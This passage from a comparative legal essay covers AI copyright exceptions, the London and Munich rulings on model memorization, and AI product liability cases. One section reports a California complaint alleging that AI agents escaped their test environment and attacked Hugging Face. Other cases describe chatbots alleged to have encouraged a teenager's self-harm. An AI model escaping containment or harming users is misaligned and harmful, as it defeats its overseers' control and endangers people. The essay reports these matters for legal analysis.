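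Neither Hamburg court had to decide whether the exception covers training a generative model, because LAION had only built a dataset. One argument that it does is that the definition is broad and doesn't limit what people may do with the results of the analysis, and training does extract statistical patterns. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under the 2019 exception, which would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with training.

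Opponents reply that the drafters were thinking of researchers who scan thousands of articles to find, for example, a drug's side effects. Such analysis produces information about the articles, whereas a generative model can produce new articles that compete with them, and it learns from their phrasing as well as from the facts they report. Opponents also cite a limit that the EU took from international treaties, under which an exception may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

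The duty in the AI Act is the best evidence in this dispute, but it shows what legislators believed in 2024, not what they meant in 2019, and it doesn't establish that the exception covers every copy made in training. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court accepted the exception for copies that serve analysis but not for song lyrics that remain in the finished model. A Hungarian court has referred the question of training to the CJEU, where an Advocate General has given an opinion.

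The two rules also give judges different amounts of freedom to consider a new kind of harm. Chhabria could consider market dilution under the fourth factor without waiting for Congress. A German judge who shared his worry would have no such factor to apply, except perhaps the treaty limit, because the legislature has already balanced the competing interests through the opt-out. But a European photographer who opts out properly doesn't need to prove any harm, whereas the writers who sued in *Kadrey* lost because they failed to prove a harm that the judge himself thought likely.

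### Singapore and Japan: the pairings reversed

So far, fair use has been the example from common law, and the written exception has been the example from civil law. Two Asian countries reverse this pairing, so we can separate the form of a rule from the legal tradition that uses it.

| | Detailed exception | Broad principle |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | Singapore | United States |
| Civil law | Germany and other EU members | Japan |

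Singapore inherited English common law, but its Copyright Act 2021 contains an exception for "computational data analysis" that is more explicit than the EU's. It covers using a work as an example to improve a computer program, and the statute gives training image recognition software as an illustration. Companies may rely on the exception for commercial purposes, and copyright owners can't opt out. A contract term that tries to exclude it is void. The developer must have lawful access to the work and generally can't rely on a copy it knows is pirated. Singapore's legislature therefore answered in advance a version of the question on which Alsup and Chhabria disagreed. Under the country's separate fair use provision, a developer that fails one of the exception's conditions can still ask a court to weigh factors.

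Japan has a code-based legal system with strong German and French influences. Its legislature created a narrow exception for computer analysis in 2009 and replaced it with a much broader one, which took effect in January 2019. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits any use of a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses. It covers copying a novel to count how often the author uses each word, but not copying it to read for pleasure. The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. A Japanese judge could consider market dilution under that condition, much as Chhabria did under the fourth factor, although the government agency responsible for copyright has taken a narrower view of the harm that counts.

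That agency, the Agency for Cultural Affairs, published its interpretation in March 2024. In its view, training falls outside Article 30-4 if the developer also intends the model to reproduce the creative expression of the works it learned from. It also gives the example of a database sold for analysis, whose owner could lose customers if others could copy it for free. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but developers got it without anyone having to sue, whereas American developers had to wait for a court to decide Ross.

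England is another common law country with a written exception. Since 2014 its copyright statute has allowed people to copy works for text and data analysis, but only for non-commercial research, so the exception is much narrower than Singapore's. A commercial developer can therefore face opposite results in two countries with the same legal tradition and form of rule, yet similar results in Singapore and Japan, which differ in both respects. The Singaporean and Japanese governments wanted to attract companies that work with data, and that aim explains the amount of copying they allow better than either the legal tradition or the form of the rule does.

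## Copyright: is a trained model a copy of what it learned from?

The copying involved in training ends when training does, and it is usually governed by the law of the country where the developer's computers are. If the finished model is also a copy of the works it learned from, copyright owners also have a claim in every country where a company stores or distributes the model. Training in Virginia would then not protect a developer from claims under German or English law if it distributed the model in those countries.

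On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of the photographs it learned from. On 11 November, a regional court in Munich held that two of OpenAI's models contain copies of nine song lyrics. These rulings come closer than any other pair of AI rulings to a controlled comparison of common law and civil law, but the cases also differed in other ways.

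### How a model can memorize

A trained model consists mainly of numbers called weights. A chatbot uses them to write one word (or part of a word) at a time, by calculating how probable each possible next word is. Training adjusts the weights so that the words that came next in the training texts become more probable. One text usually has little effect, because millions of others pull the weights in other directions. But if the same lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, the model may learn the exact sequence. Memorization means that a model stores training material in a way that allows the material to be reproduced.

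Suppose a song has 200 words, and the software picks each next word according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 0.5, which would be very good guessing, the chance of getting the whole song right is

0.5²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

If the model gives each correct word a probability of 0.99, the chance of reproducing the whole text is 13%, and at 0.999 it is 82%. A long, accurate reproduction is therefore strong evidence that the model has learned that particular text and not just the general patterns of song lyrics.

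The two courts heard similar accounts of the technology. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the user's description. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice recorded that the experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to a training image. The experts presumed that this happens mainly because a picture appears many times in the data or the developer repeats the training too often. A network can use most of its weights for general patterns and a few for individual pictures. The Munich court recorded that a chatbot sometimes repeats training text, for example because the text appeared on many websites.

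One expert in London, Professor Brox, also compared file sizes. A training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the model's weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. That is about 0.6 bytes for each of the nearly six billion images in the dataset, less than a computer normally needs to store one letter. The model therefore can't hold all the images, but it could still hold a few. Nine song lyrics of 2,000 characters each would take up only about 1/190,000 of a file that size.

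### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In 2023, Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, sued Stability AI, the English company behind Stable Diffusion. It accused the company of taking millions of pictures from Getty's websites to train the model. Getty had dropped most of its copyright case by the end of the trial in June 2025.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
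| Copying during training | Dropped | No evidence that any training took place in the UK |
| Copying in the generated images | Dropped | Stability had blocked the prompts in question, so Getty already had most of what it wanted |
| Infringement of database rights | Dropped | Depended on the first two claims |
| Use of Getty's trade marks | Succeeded in small part | Some generated images bore a distorted Getty or iStock watermark |
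| Importing and distributing an "infringing copy" | Failed | The model had never contained a copy |

Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI* adds that Getty relied on only 13 sample works for its claim about generated images, and that Stability's witnesses testified that nobody had downloaded training data to British computers. The law blog TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls it ironic that the UK's narrow exception for data mining, which gives owners stricter protection on paper, also gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, where British owners can't use British law against them.

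The remaining copyright claim rested on an import provision in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. An article, such as a pirated record pressed abroad, counts as an "infringing copy" if someone imports it into the UK and making it there would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because Stability had to copy Getty's photographs to make the model, even though Getty didn't claim that the model stores them.

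The judge, Joanna Smith, first had to decide whether a model, which people download over the internet, can be an "article". Stability argued that an article must be a physical object, but Smith disagreed. English courts read most statutes as "always speaking", applying their words to technology Parliament could not have foreseen. In 1988 an electronic copy had to be stored on something like a floppy disk or a tape, whereas today it can be stored in the cloud, and the statute's purpose of protecting copyright owners applies in both cases.

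Smith then turned to the words "infringing copy". The closest precedent was *Sony v Ball* (2004), which held that a memory chip is an infringing copy while it contains an unlawful copy of Sony's data, even if only for a fraction of a second. Getty relied on the judge's remark that only the moment of making counts, so the article need not keep the copy afterwards. Smith replied that the chip had contained a copy for a moment, while the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" they had learned.

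Getty also warned that companies could copy works abroad and import the resulting models. Smith answered that Parliament can't have meant to cover a model that is not a copy. This is the weakest step in her reasoning, because it assumes what Getty disputed.

Smith also made findings of fact in case a higher court disagreed with her. She found that people in the UK had downloaded the model many times, perhaps millions, and that these downloads would count as imports. Using the model through Stability's website would not count, because the model stays on servers abroad. Even a complete victory for Getty on appeal would therefore probably not cover chatbots that run on foreign servers.

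The question for the Court of Appeal is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Smith allowed Getty to appeal on this point because it was "both novel and important" and no UK court had considered it before, CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports. Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

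### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and a children's song about a Christmas bakery. The official text of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), states as a fact that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

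GEMA's evidence was a set of chats in which its lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by a song's title, then asked for the chorus or a verse. ChatGPT answered with the lyrics, with some changes. The lawyers made sure that it did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. For some of the chats, they customized ChatGPT by telling it that it was an expert who knew all lyrics and could repeat them correctly and completely. This instruction might have encouraged the model to quote lyrics, but it contained none, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that the model had stored them.

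The court compared the answers with the original lyrics. PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges considered the lyrics too long and complex for chance to explain the match, which is the same argument as the 200-word calculation, but without numbers. They held that this kind of storage is reproduction, the German statute's term for copying, because the lyrics are fixed in the model and a user can make them visible again by asking. A song counts as copied even if it is in the weights only as probabilities and no separate file or block of data can be identified as holding it, because the EU directive behind the German rule covers copies in any form.

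OpenAI couldn't rely on the text and data mining exception for this storage. The law professor Förster (2026) divides the ruling into three phases. In the first, the developer prepares the training data, and the exception permits the copies this requires. In the second, training leaves lyrics in the model, and the exception doesn't cover them because lyrics that stay in the weights no longer help anyone prepare an analysis. In the third, the chatbot gives users the lyrics, and OpenAI is responsible for what they receive. The court accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who asks a plain question.

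According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. On the main claims, it ordered OpenAI to stop storing the nine lyrics in the models and showing them to users, disclose its revenue from them, and pay damages in an amount yet to be determined.

The Munich court's order about storing the lyrics may be the hardest to obey. Getty dropped its claim about generated images after Stability blocked certain prompts. A similar filter on ChatGPT could stop the lyrics from reaching users, but they would remain in the model, and under the court's ruling that alone infringes copyright.

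### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA's second case, against Suno, went to the same chamber of the Munich court. Suno is an American company that lets users generate songs from short descriptions. GEMA sued on 21 January 2025 over six works, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The claim concerned the compositions, not the recordings (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). On 31 July 2026, the court ruled for GEMA on most points.

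SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) gives the most detailed account. GEMA's prompts contained only a song's title, its original lyrics and a musical style, and it needed between 4 and 176 prompts per song to get the results it presented in court. The judges listened to the tracks themselves, studied both sides' expert reports and refused to appoint their own expert. They concluded that two versions of Suno's model had memorized the songs.

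This evidence is weaker than the evidence against OpenAI. One match in 176 attempts is a rate of about 0.6%, and choosing the best of 176 songs makes a chance resemblance more likely. The lyrics in the prompt also narrow down the rhythm. But chance is a poor explanation for a match that extends to melody, harmony and arrangement. GEMA also lost one argument because of the large number of attempts. Under one German provision, a company "makes available" a work if people can get it at a time they choose, and the court doubted that this describes a song that may take 176 tries. GEMA won on a broader right instead.

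The court also ruled on the training, which had taken place in the United States. A German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against the same infringer before one court, and the judges interpreted it to cover copying abroad. A songwriter or record label suing alone could not have used this provision. An EU regulation required the court to apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. For the training, this was American law, so the three German judges had to decide whether Suno's copying was fair use.

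They found that all four factors counted against Suno. The table compares their reasons, as SKW Schwarz reports them, with the American rulings.

| Factor | Munich, 2026 | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Suno's results closely resembled the originals, and it had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to get the songs | Alsup and Chhabria found training highly transformative, but without proof of infringing output |
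| Nature of the work | The results used the creative parts of the songs | Bibas found headnotes not very creative, which helped Ross |
| Amount copied | The songs reached the public through Suno's results | Bibas sided with Ross because users never saw a headnote |
| Market | Suno's songs could replace the originals, and Suno hadn't proved otherwise | The authors in *Kadrey* lost because they offered no useful evidence of market harm |

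On the third factor, the Munich judges and Bibas both asked what reaches the public, and they reached opposite answers because the facts differed. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the court expressly distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, in which the plaintiffs had not shown that the models closely reproduced their books. An American judge could have written this part of the opinion, and that does not fit Legrand's claim that civil lawyers and common lawyers understand rules in incompatible ways, although a single ruling by one chamber is weak evidence against so broad a claim.

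The Munich court, however, judged the training by six songs that the model reproduced, while Alsup and Chhabria asked whether training as such has a new purpose. This leaves a gap, because if a model trained on a million songs can reproduce six of them, the Munich approach gives little guidance on the other 999,994. The orders likewise cover only the six works, though Munich Regional Court I (2026) expressly includes altered versions of them.

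One order reaches beyond Germany and requires Suno to stop copying the songs for training "within the territory of the United States of America", in Bristows' translation. Each breach can cost Suno up to 250,000 euros, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Universal and Sony are suing the company in America over its training. If an American court finds that the training is fair use, American law will allow Suno to do copying in the United States that a German court has forbidden.

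Suno had also argued that the EU's AI Act governs its duties towards copyright owners. The court replied that a company can meet the Act's transparency duties and still infringe copyright, because those duties exist to help owners enforce their rights.

### Why London and Munich disagreed

The details of the English and German rulings of November 2025 do not support reading them as a clash of legal traditions between a cautious English judge and a German court protective of authors.

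The two statutes define copying in much the same way. The English one covers reproduction "in any material form", including electronic storage, and Britain adapted its copyright law to the same EU directive before it left the EU. Smith cited a 2022 CJEU ruling on cloud storage to support her view that an article need not be physical. But the two cases relied on different provisions. GEMA could use the ordinary ban on copying because OpenAI ran its models partly on servers in Germany and answered users there. Getty had only the rule on imports left after it dropped its other copyright claims.

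Getty's choice of argument mattered more. The Munich court decided whether a model that had memorized nine lyrics contains copies of them. Smith did not have to decide that question about photographs, because Getty did not claim that the model had memorized any, and she noted that there was no evidence that it had. If we apply each court's reasoning to the other's facts, most of the conflict between the rulings disappears.

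| | No stored work shown, as in London | Stored work shown, as in Munich |
|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | Not an infringing copy (decided) | Probably an infringing copy, because the model contains one |
| Munich reasoning | Probably no copy in the model | A copy (decided) |

The prediction in the upper right cell is the less certain of the two, because another English judge might say that weights hold only patterns, no matter how exactly a user can recover a work from them. But Smith required only that an article has at some point "consisted of/stored/contained a copy". She also stressed the lack of evidence of memorization, which she probably would not have done if memorization made no difference.

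Getty probably argued as it did because a memorization claim covers only the works that an owner can get the model to reproduce. If the model reproduced 1 photograph in 10,000, the owner of a million photographs could sue over 100 of them. Getty's theory would have covered every picture used in training. GEMA brought the narrower claim and won on nine lyrics and then on six songs.

The facts also favored GEMA. A hit song's lyrics are short and appear on many websites, whereas most of Getty's photographs probably appear less often. Getty's watermark was repeated in a similar way to lyrics. It appeared on a great many of the Getty pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, and the model reproduced it. Getty's only success, on trade marks, came from those reproductions.

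Some of the difference in evidence comes from procedure, as supporters of the institutional view would expect. GEMA needed little more than screenshots. Getty needed to know where Stability had trained its model, which an outsider can't easily find out. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reports Getty's complaint that it had spent "millions of pounds" on the case and that the law demands too little transparency from developers. But procedure doesn't explain all of the difference. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling of 2011, English courts can hear claims about foreign copyright against companies within their jurisdiction, and Stability is an English company. Getty could at least have tried to bring its claim about American training in London, but it sued in the United States instead.

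The courts often used legal methods associated with the other tradition. Smith started from a statute, worked through its definitions section by section, and refused to consider the lawyers' factual analogies because she found them of no real help. She also quoted an English rule that judges "cannot fill gaps" in an Act of Parliament. The Munich court, however, filled a gap in German procedure, which lacks American-style discovery of the other side's records. It created a right to information by applying the German code's general clause on good faith by analogy.

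The two systems do differ in how they treat foreign law. English courts usually treat it as a fact that the parties have to prove, and Smith heard evidence on New York law about Getty's licenses. German judges must find out foreign law themselves, so the Munich court read the American cases in the library of a Munich research institute and declined to hear an expert. That approach made it easier for the court to rule on fair use, but it can't explain why the courts disagreed in November 2025, when neither had to decide an American copyright question.

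To compare the two traditions fairly, we would need an English case in which the copyright owner shows that a model has memorized a work. Getty's appeal can't provide one, because it is based on Getty's position that the model stores no copies.

### What the rulings bind today

Smith's ruling binds the county courts in England and Wales. Other High Court judges will normally follow it but are not required to, while a Court of Appeal judgment would bind them all. Her ruling does not settle the law on training in Britain or on generated images that copy a work. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she had wording added to her order to make clear that Getty had withdrawn its claims on both points and that she had not decided them.

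The Munich rulings bind only the parties, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the OpenAI ruling covers only the nine lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists that case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. While it is pending, GEMA can enforce the ruling, but only if it provides security of 200,000 euros for each of the two prohibitions. The Suno ruling was still open to appeal when the court published it. The same chamber issued both rulings, so their agreement is weak evidence that German case law is settling.

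The Munich judges did not wait for the CJEU to decide a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, in which it could overrule their reading of EU law. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the Advocate General thinks Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini. German courts will have to follow the CJEU's judgment. English courts no longer have to, since Britain left the EU, but they may take it into account.

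## Liability: must someone be hurt before there is a rule?

Someone who wants compensation for an injury has to be injured first, whereas a photographer can sue over a copy that hasn't cost him anything. A legislature can write the injury rule before anyone is injured, but it then has to decide who should pay for injuries that nobody has seen yet.

### Careless conduct and defective products

Most claims over injuries from AI allege either that a company was careless or that its product was defective. Common law lawyers call a claim for carelessness negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused his injury. American judges sometimes test reasonable care with arithmetic, as Judge Learned Hand did in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Suppose a safety check that sends chatbot users with alarming symptoms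 to a doctor costs 2 million dollars a year and would prevent 40 injuries that cost 80,000 each. The injuries cost

40 × 80,000 = 3.2 million dollars,

so a company that leaves out the check is careless.

Civil codes use the concept of fault instead, and physical injury fits easily under both the French clause on fault and section 823 of the German code, which protects body and health. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) finds that the two traditions reach similar results, although civil law countries list wrongful conduct in their statutes and common law courts define it through duties of care. Courts in both traditions ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and they use foreseeability to limit liability. Erdélyi and Erdélyi expect AI to make that limit harder to apply because nobody can predict everything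 a learning system will do. They propose a fund, financed at least partly by the AI industry, for victims whose claims would fail because the harm was unforeseeable.

The problem is more serious if a company has to foresee the specific output that causes harm than if it has to foresee only the general kind of harm. Engineers can predict that a chatbot will give some users dangerous medical advice, but not which sentence will hurt a particular user.

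Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Judges in both traditions took early steps towards this rule. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California held the maker of a home power tool liable to a man hit by a flying piece of wood, without requiring him to prove carelessness. In 1968 Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a vaccine manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault, in a case brought by a farmer whose chickens had died after a contaminated vaccination. The EU's first product liability directive followed in 1985.

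Most American states recognize defects in design, manufacturing and warnings (George Mason University, 2026). A manufacturing defect means that one item differs from its design, like a cracked bottle, so AI cases mostly concern design and warnings. To judge a design, courts often ask whether a safer one was available, which makes strict liability resemble negligence.

Almost every such case about AI raises two questions: whether software is a product, and who has to prove the defect and its link to the injury when only the company can see how the system works.

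### Garcia: a product, as far as its design goes

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, mostly ones that imitated characters from a television series. She also sued the company's founders and Google, their former employer, which had supplied the company with computing power. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the claim.

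In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed. The company had argued that its app was a service and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that software is not a tangible good. The text that Florida's courts follow doesn't define a product and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in cases about video games and Dungeons & Dragons. But in 2022 a Florida trial court accepted that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where the claimant alleged that it had distracted a driver.

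Conway separated the app's design from its content. Garcia complained about what the characters wrote, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in it, but not so far as they arise from the ideas it expressed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Under this reasoning, however, a claimant can redescribe almost any harmful sentence as the result of a missing filter.

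On negligence, Conway found that the company did not have custody of the boy, the usual source of a duty to prevent self-harm. She relied instead on a 1992 Florida Supreme Court ruling that a duty arises whenever an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others. Under this broad test of foreseeability, Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have predicted a particular conversation. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the company had not directed its conduct at the mother.

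The case ended in a settlement. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 covered the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

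Lawyers interpret the *Garcia* ruling differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending their design-focused approach from social media to chatbots, while Mondaq describes the product question as still open when the case settled. Chambers' reading is closer to Conway's wording, but Mondaq's better reflects the ruling's legal weight. Conway relied on persuasive authority, including a recommendation in a case about the dating app Grindr, which ended before any judge adopted the recommendation. Her own ruling is also only persuasive, and it did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Even a federal appeal could not have settled the matter for good, because the Florida Supreme Court has the last word on Florida law.

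### Raine and the growing pile of ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. According to Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint, he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, and it later encouraged him to harm himself. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

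*Raine* has not produced a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. The California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) dealt instead with how to handle it together with similar lawsuits. The request that led to the order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed eight of the lawsuits. Five of them concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Only two involve minors, so the lack of age checks, which helped Garcia, will be of little use to most of these families.

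In July 2026, lawyers told the judge that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift expects the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By August the judge had got as far as appointing the claimants' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

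*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the California courts agree, the families keep their negligence claims but lose their strict liability claims. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) lists free speech and Section 230 as two other open questions. Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, shields online services from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because they write their own answers, but judges could still disagree about answers that repeat other people's text.

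In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a related lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). State and federal judges may therefore answer the same question differently until the Supreme Court of California rules on it. In Florida, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University because it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The Florida case is harder for a claimant than *Raine* because the victims were not using the chatbot.

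### A jury verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* got much further, partly because a car is clearly a product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using its driver assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

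The lawsuit began in 2021. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury consider other claims and punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensation at 59 million dollars for Benavides Leon's parents and 70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and added 200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's bill was therefore

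0.33 × 129 million + 200 million ≈ 243 million dollars.

The two sides agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that they disagree about which compensatory damages count. If only Tesla's share of about $43 million counts, the total Tesla owes falls to 43 + 3 × 43 = $172 million. If all $129 million counts, the cap on punitive damages is $387 million and the verdict stands.

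Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of all three states have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

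A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, so later courts have nothing to follow. More than five years after the lawsuit began, *Benavides* has produced a large award but no binding rule. The award can still change how companies behave, and it may encourage them to settle. In September 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports. Each such settlement removes a case that might have reached an appeals court.

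### California sues over a risk

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI without seeking compensation for any injured person. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days and calls it "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

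California bases its claims on its unfair competition statute and on public nuisance, an old common law wrong that the state wrote into its Civil Code in 1872. Traditionally, a public nuisance is something like a blocked road or a polluted river that interferes with a right the whole public shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

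Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma refused to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers. The California precedent helps the attorney general, but the lead paint was already on the walls, while much of his case concerns attacks that may happen. So far the case consists of a complaint, and the court has not ruled on the pleadings. If it succeeds, it will show that a common law court can order precautions before anyone is injured, provided that a public official brings the case.

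### The EU writes software into product liability

The European Commission proposed a new product liability directive in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU adopted it in October 2024 as Directive 2024/2853. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive defines products to include software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

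A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider that a product may keep learning after release. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Claimants can recover for physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they never use for work.

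Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in two ways. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Courts must also make certain presumptions, which means treating something as true unless the company disproves it:

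| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence, the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

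The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of a technology complex enough to make proof difficult. Companies keep a defense from 1985 that lets them escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defense in some cases.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act of 1989. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely on the directive against a company. Judges must read the existing national law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording permits, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after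 9 December 2026, so the old ones will govern many injuries for years. Ireland, a common law country, must adopt the directive like any other member state. England does not have to, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The Commission had proposed a second directive on the same day in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive dealt with fault instead of defective products, so it could have covered harms such as discrimination and applied to companies that use AI as well as those that make it. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that this fault caused what the AI system did.

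The product liability directive doesn't help the rejected job applicant from the discussion of hiring tools, because she has no physical injury. The AI Liability Directive could have given her access to the records she needs and spared her from having to explain how the employer's mistake had affected the software's ranking.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Parliament and the member states had made little progress on it, and industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already did enough. The Commission was also promising to reduce regulation at the time. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would mainly benefit the largest technology companies. The Commission completed the withdrawal later that year.

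Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees the two directives as signs that lawmakers increasingly recognize a gap in AI liability. The withdrawal suggests that they agree more on the gap than on how to fill it. Fault-based claims still fall under 27 national laws, so an applicant in France and one in Germany may need different evidence for claims about the same software.

### One injury, two routes

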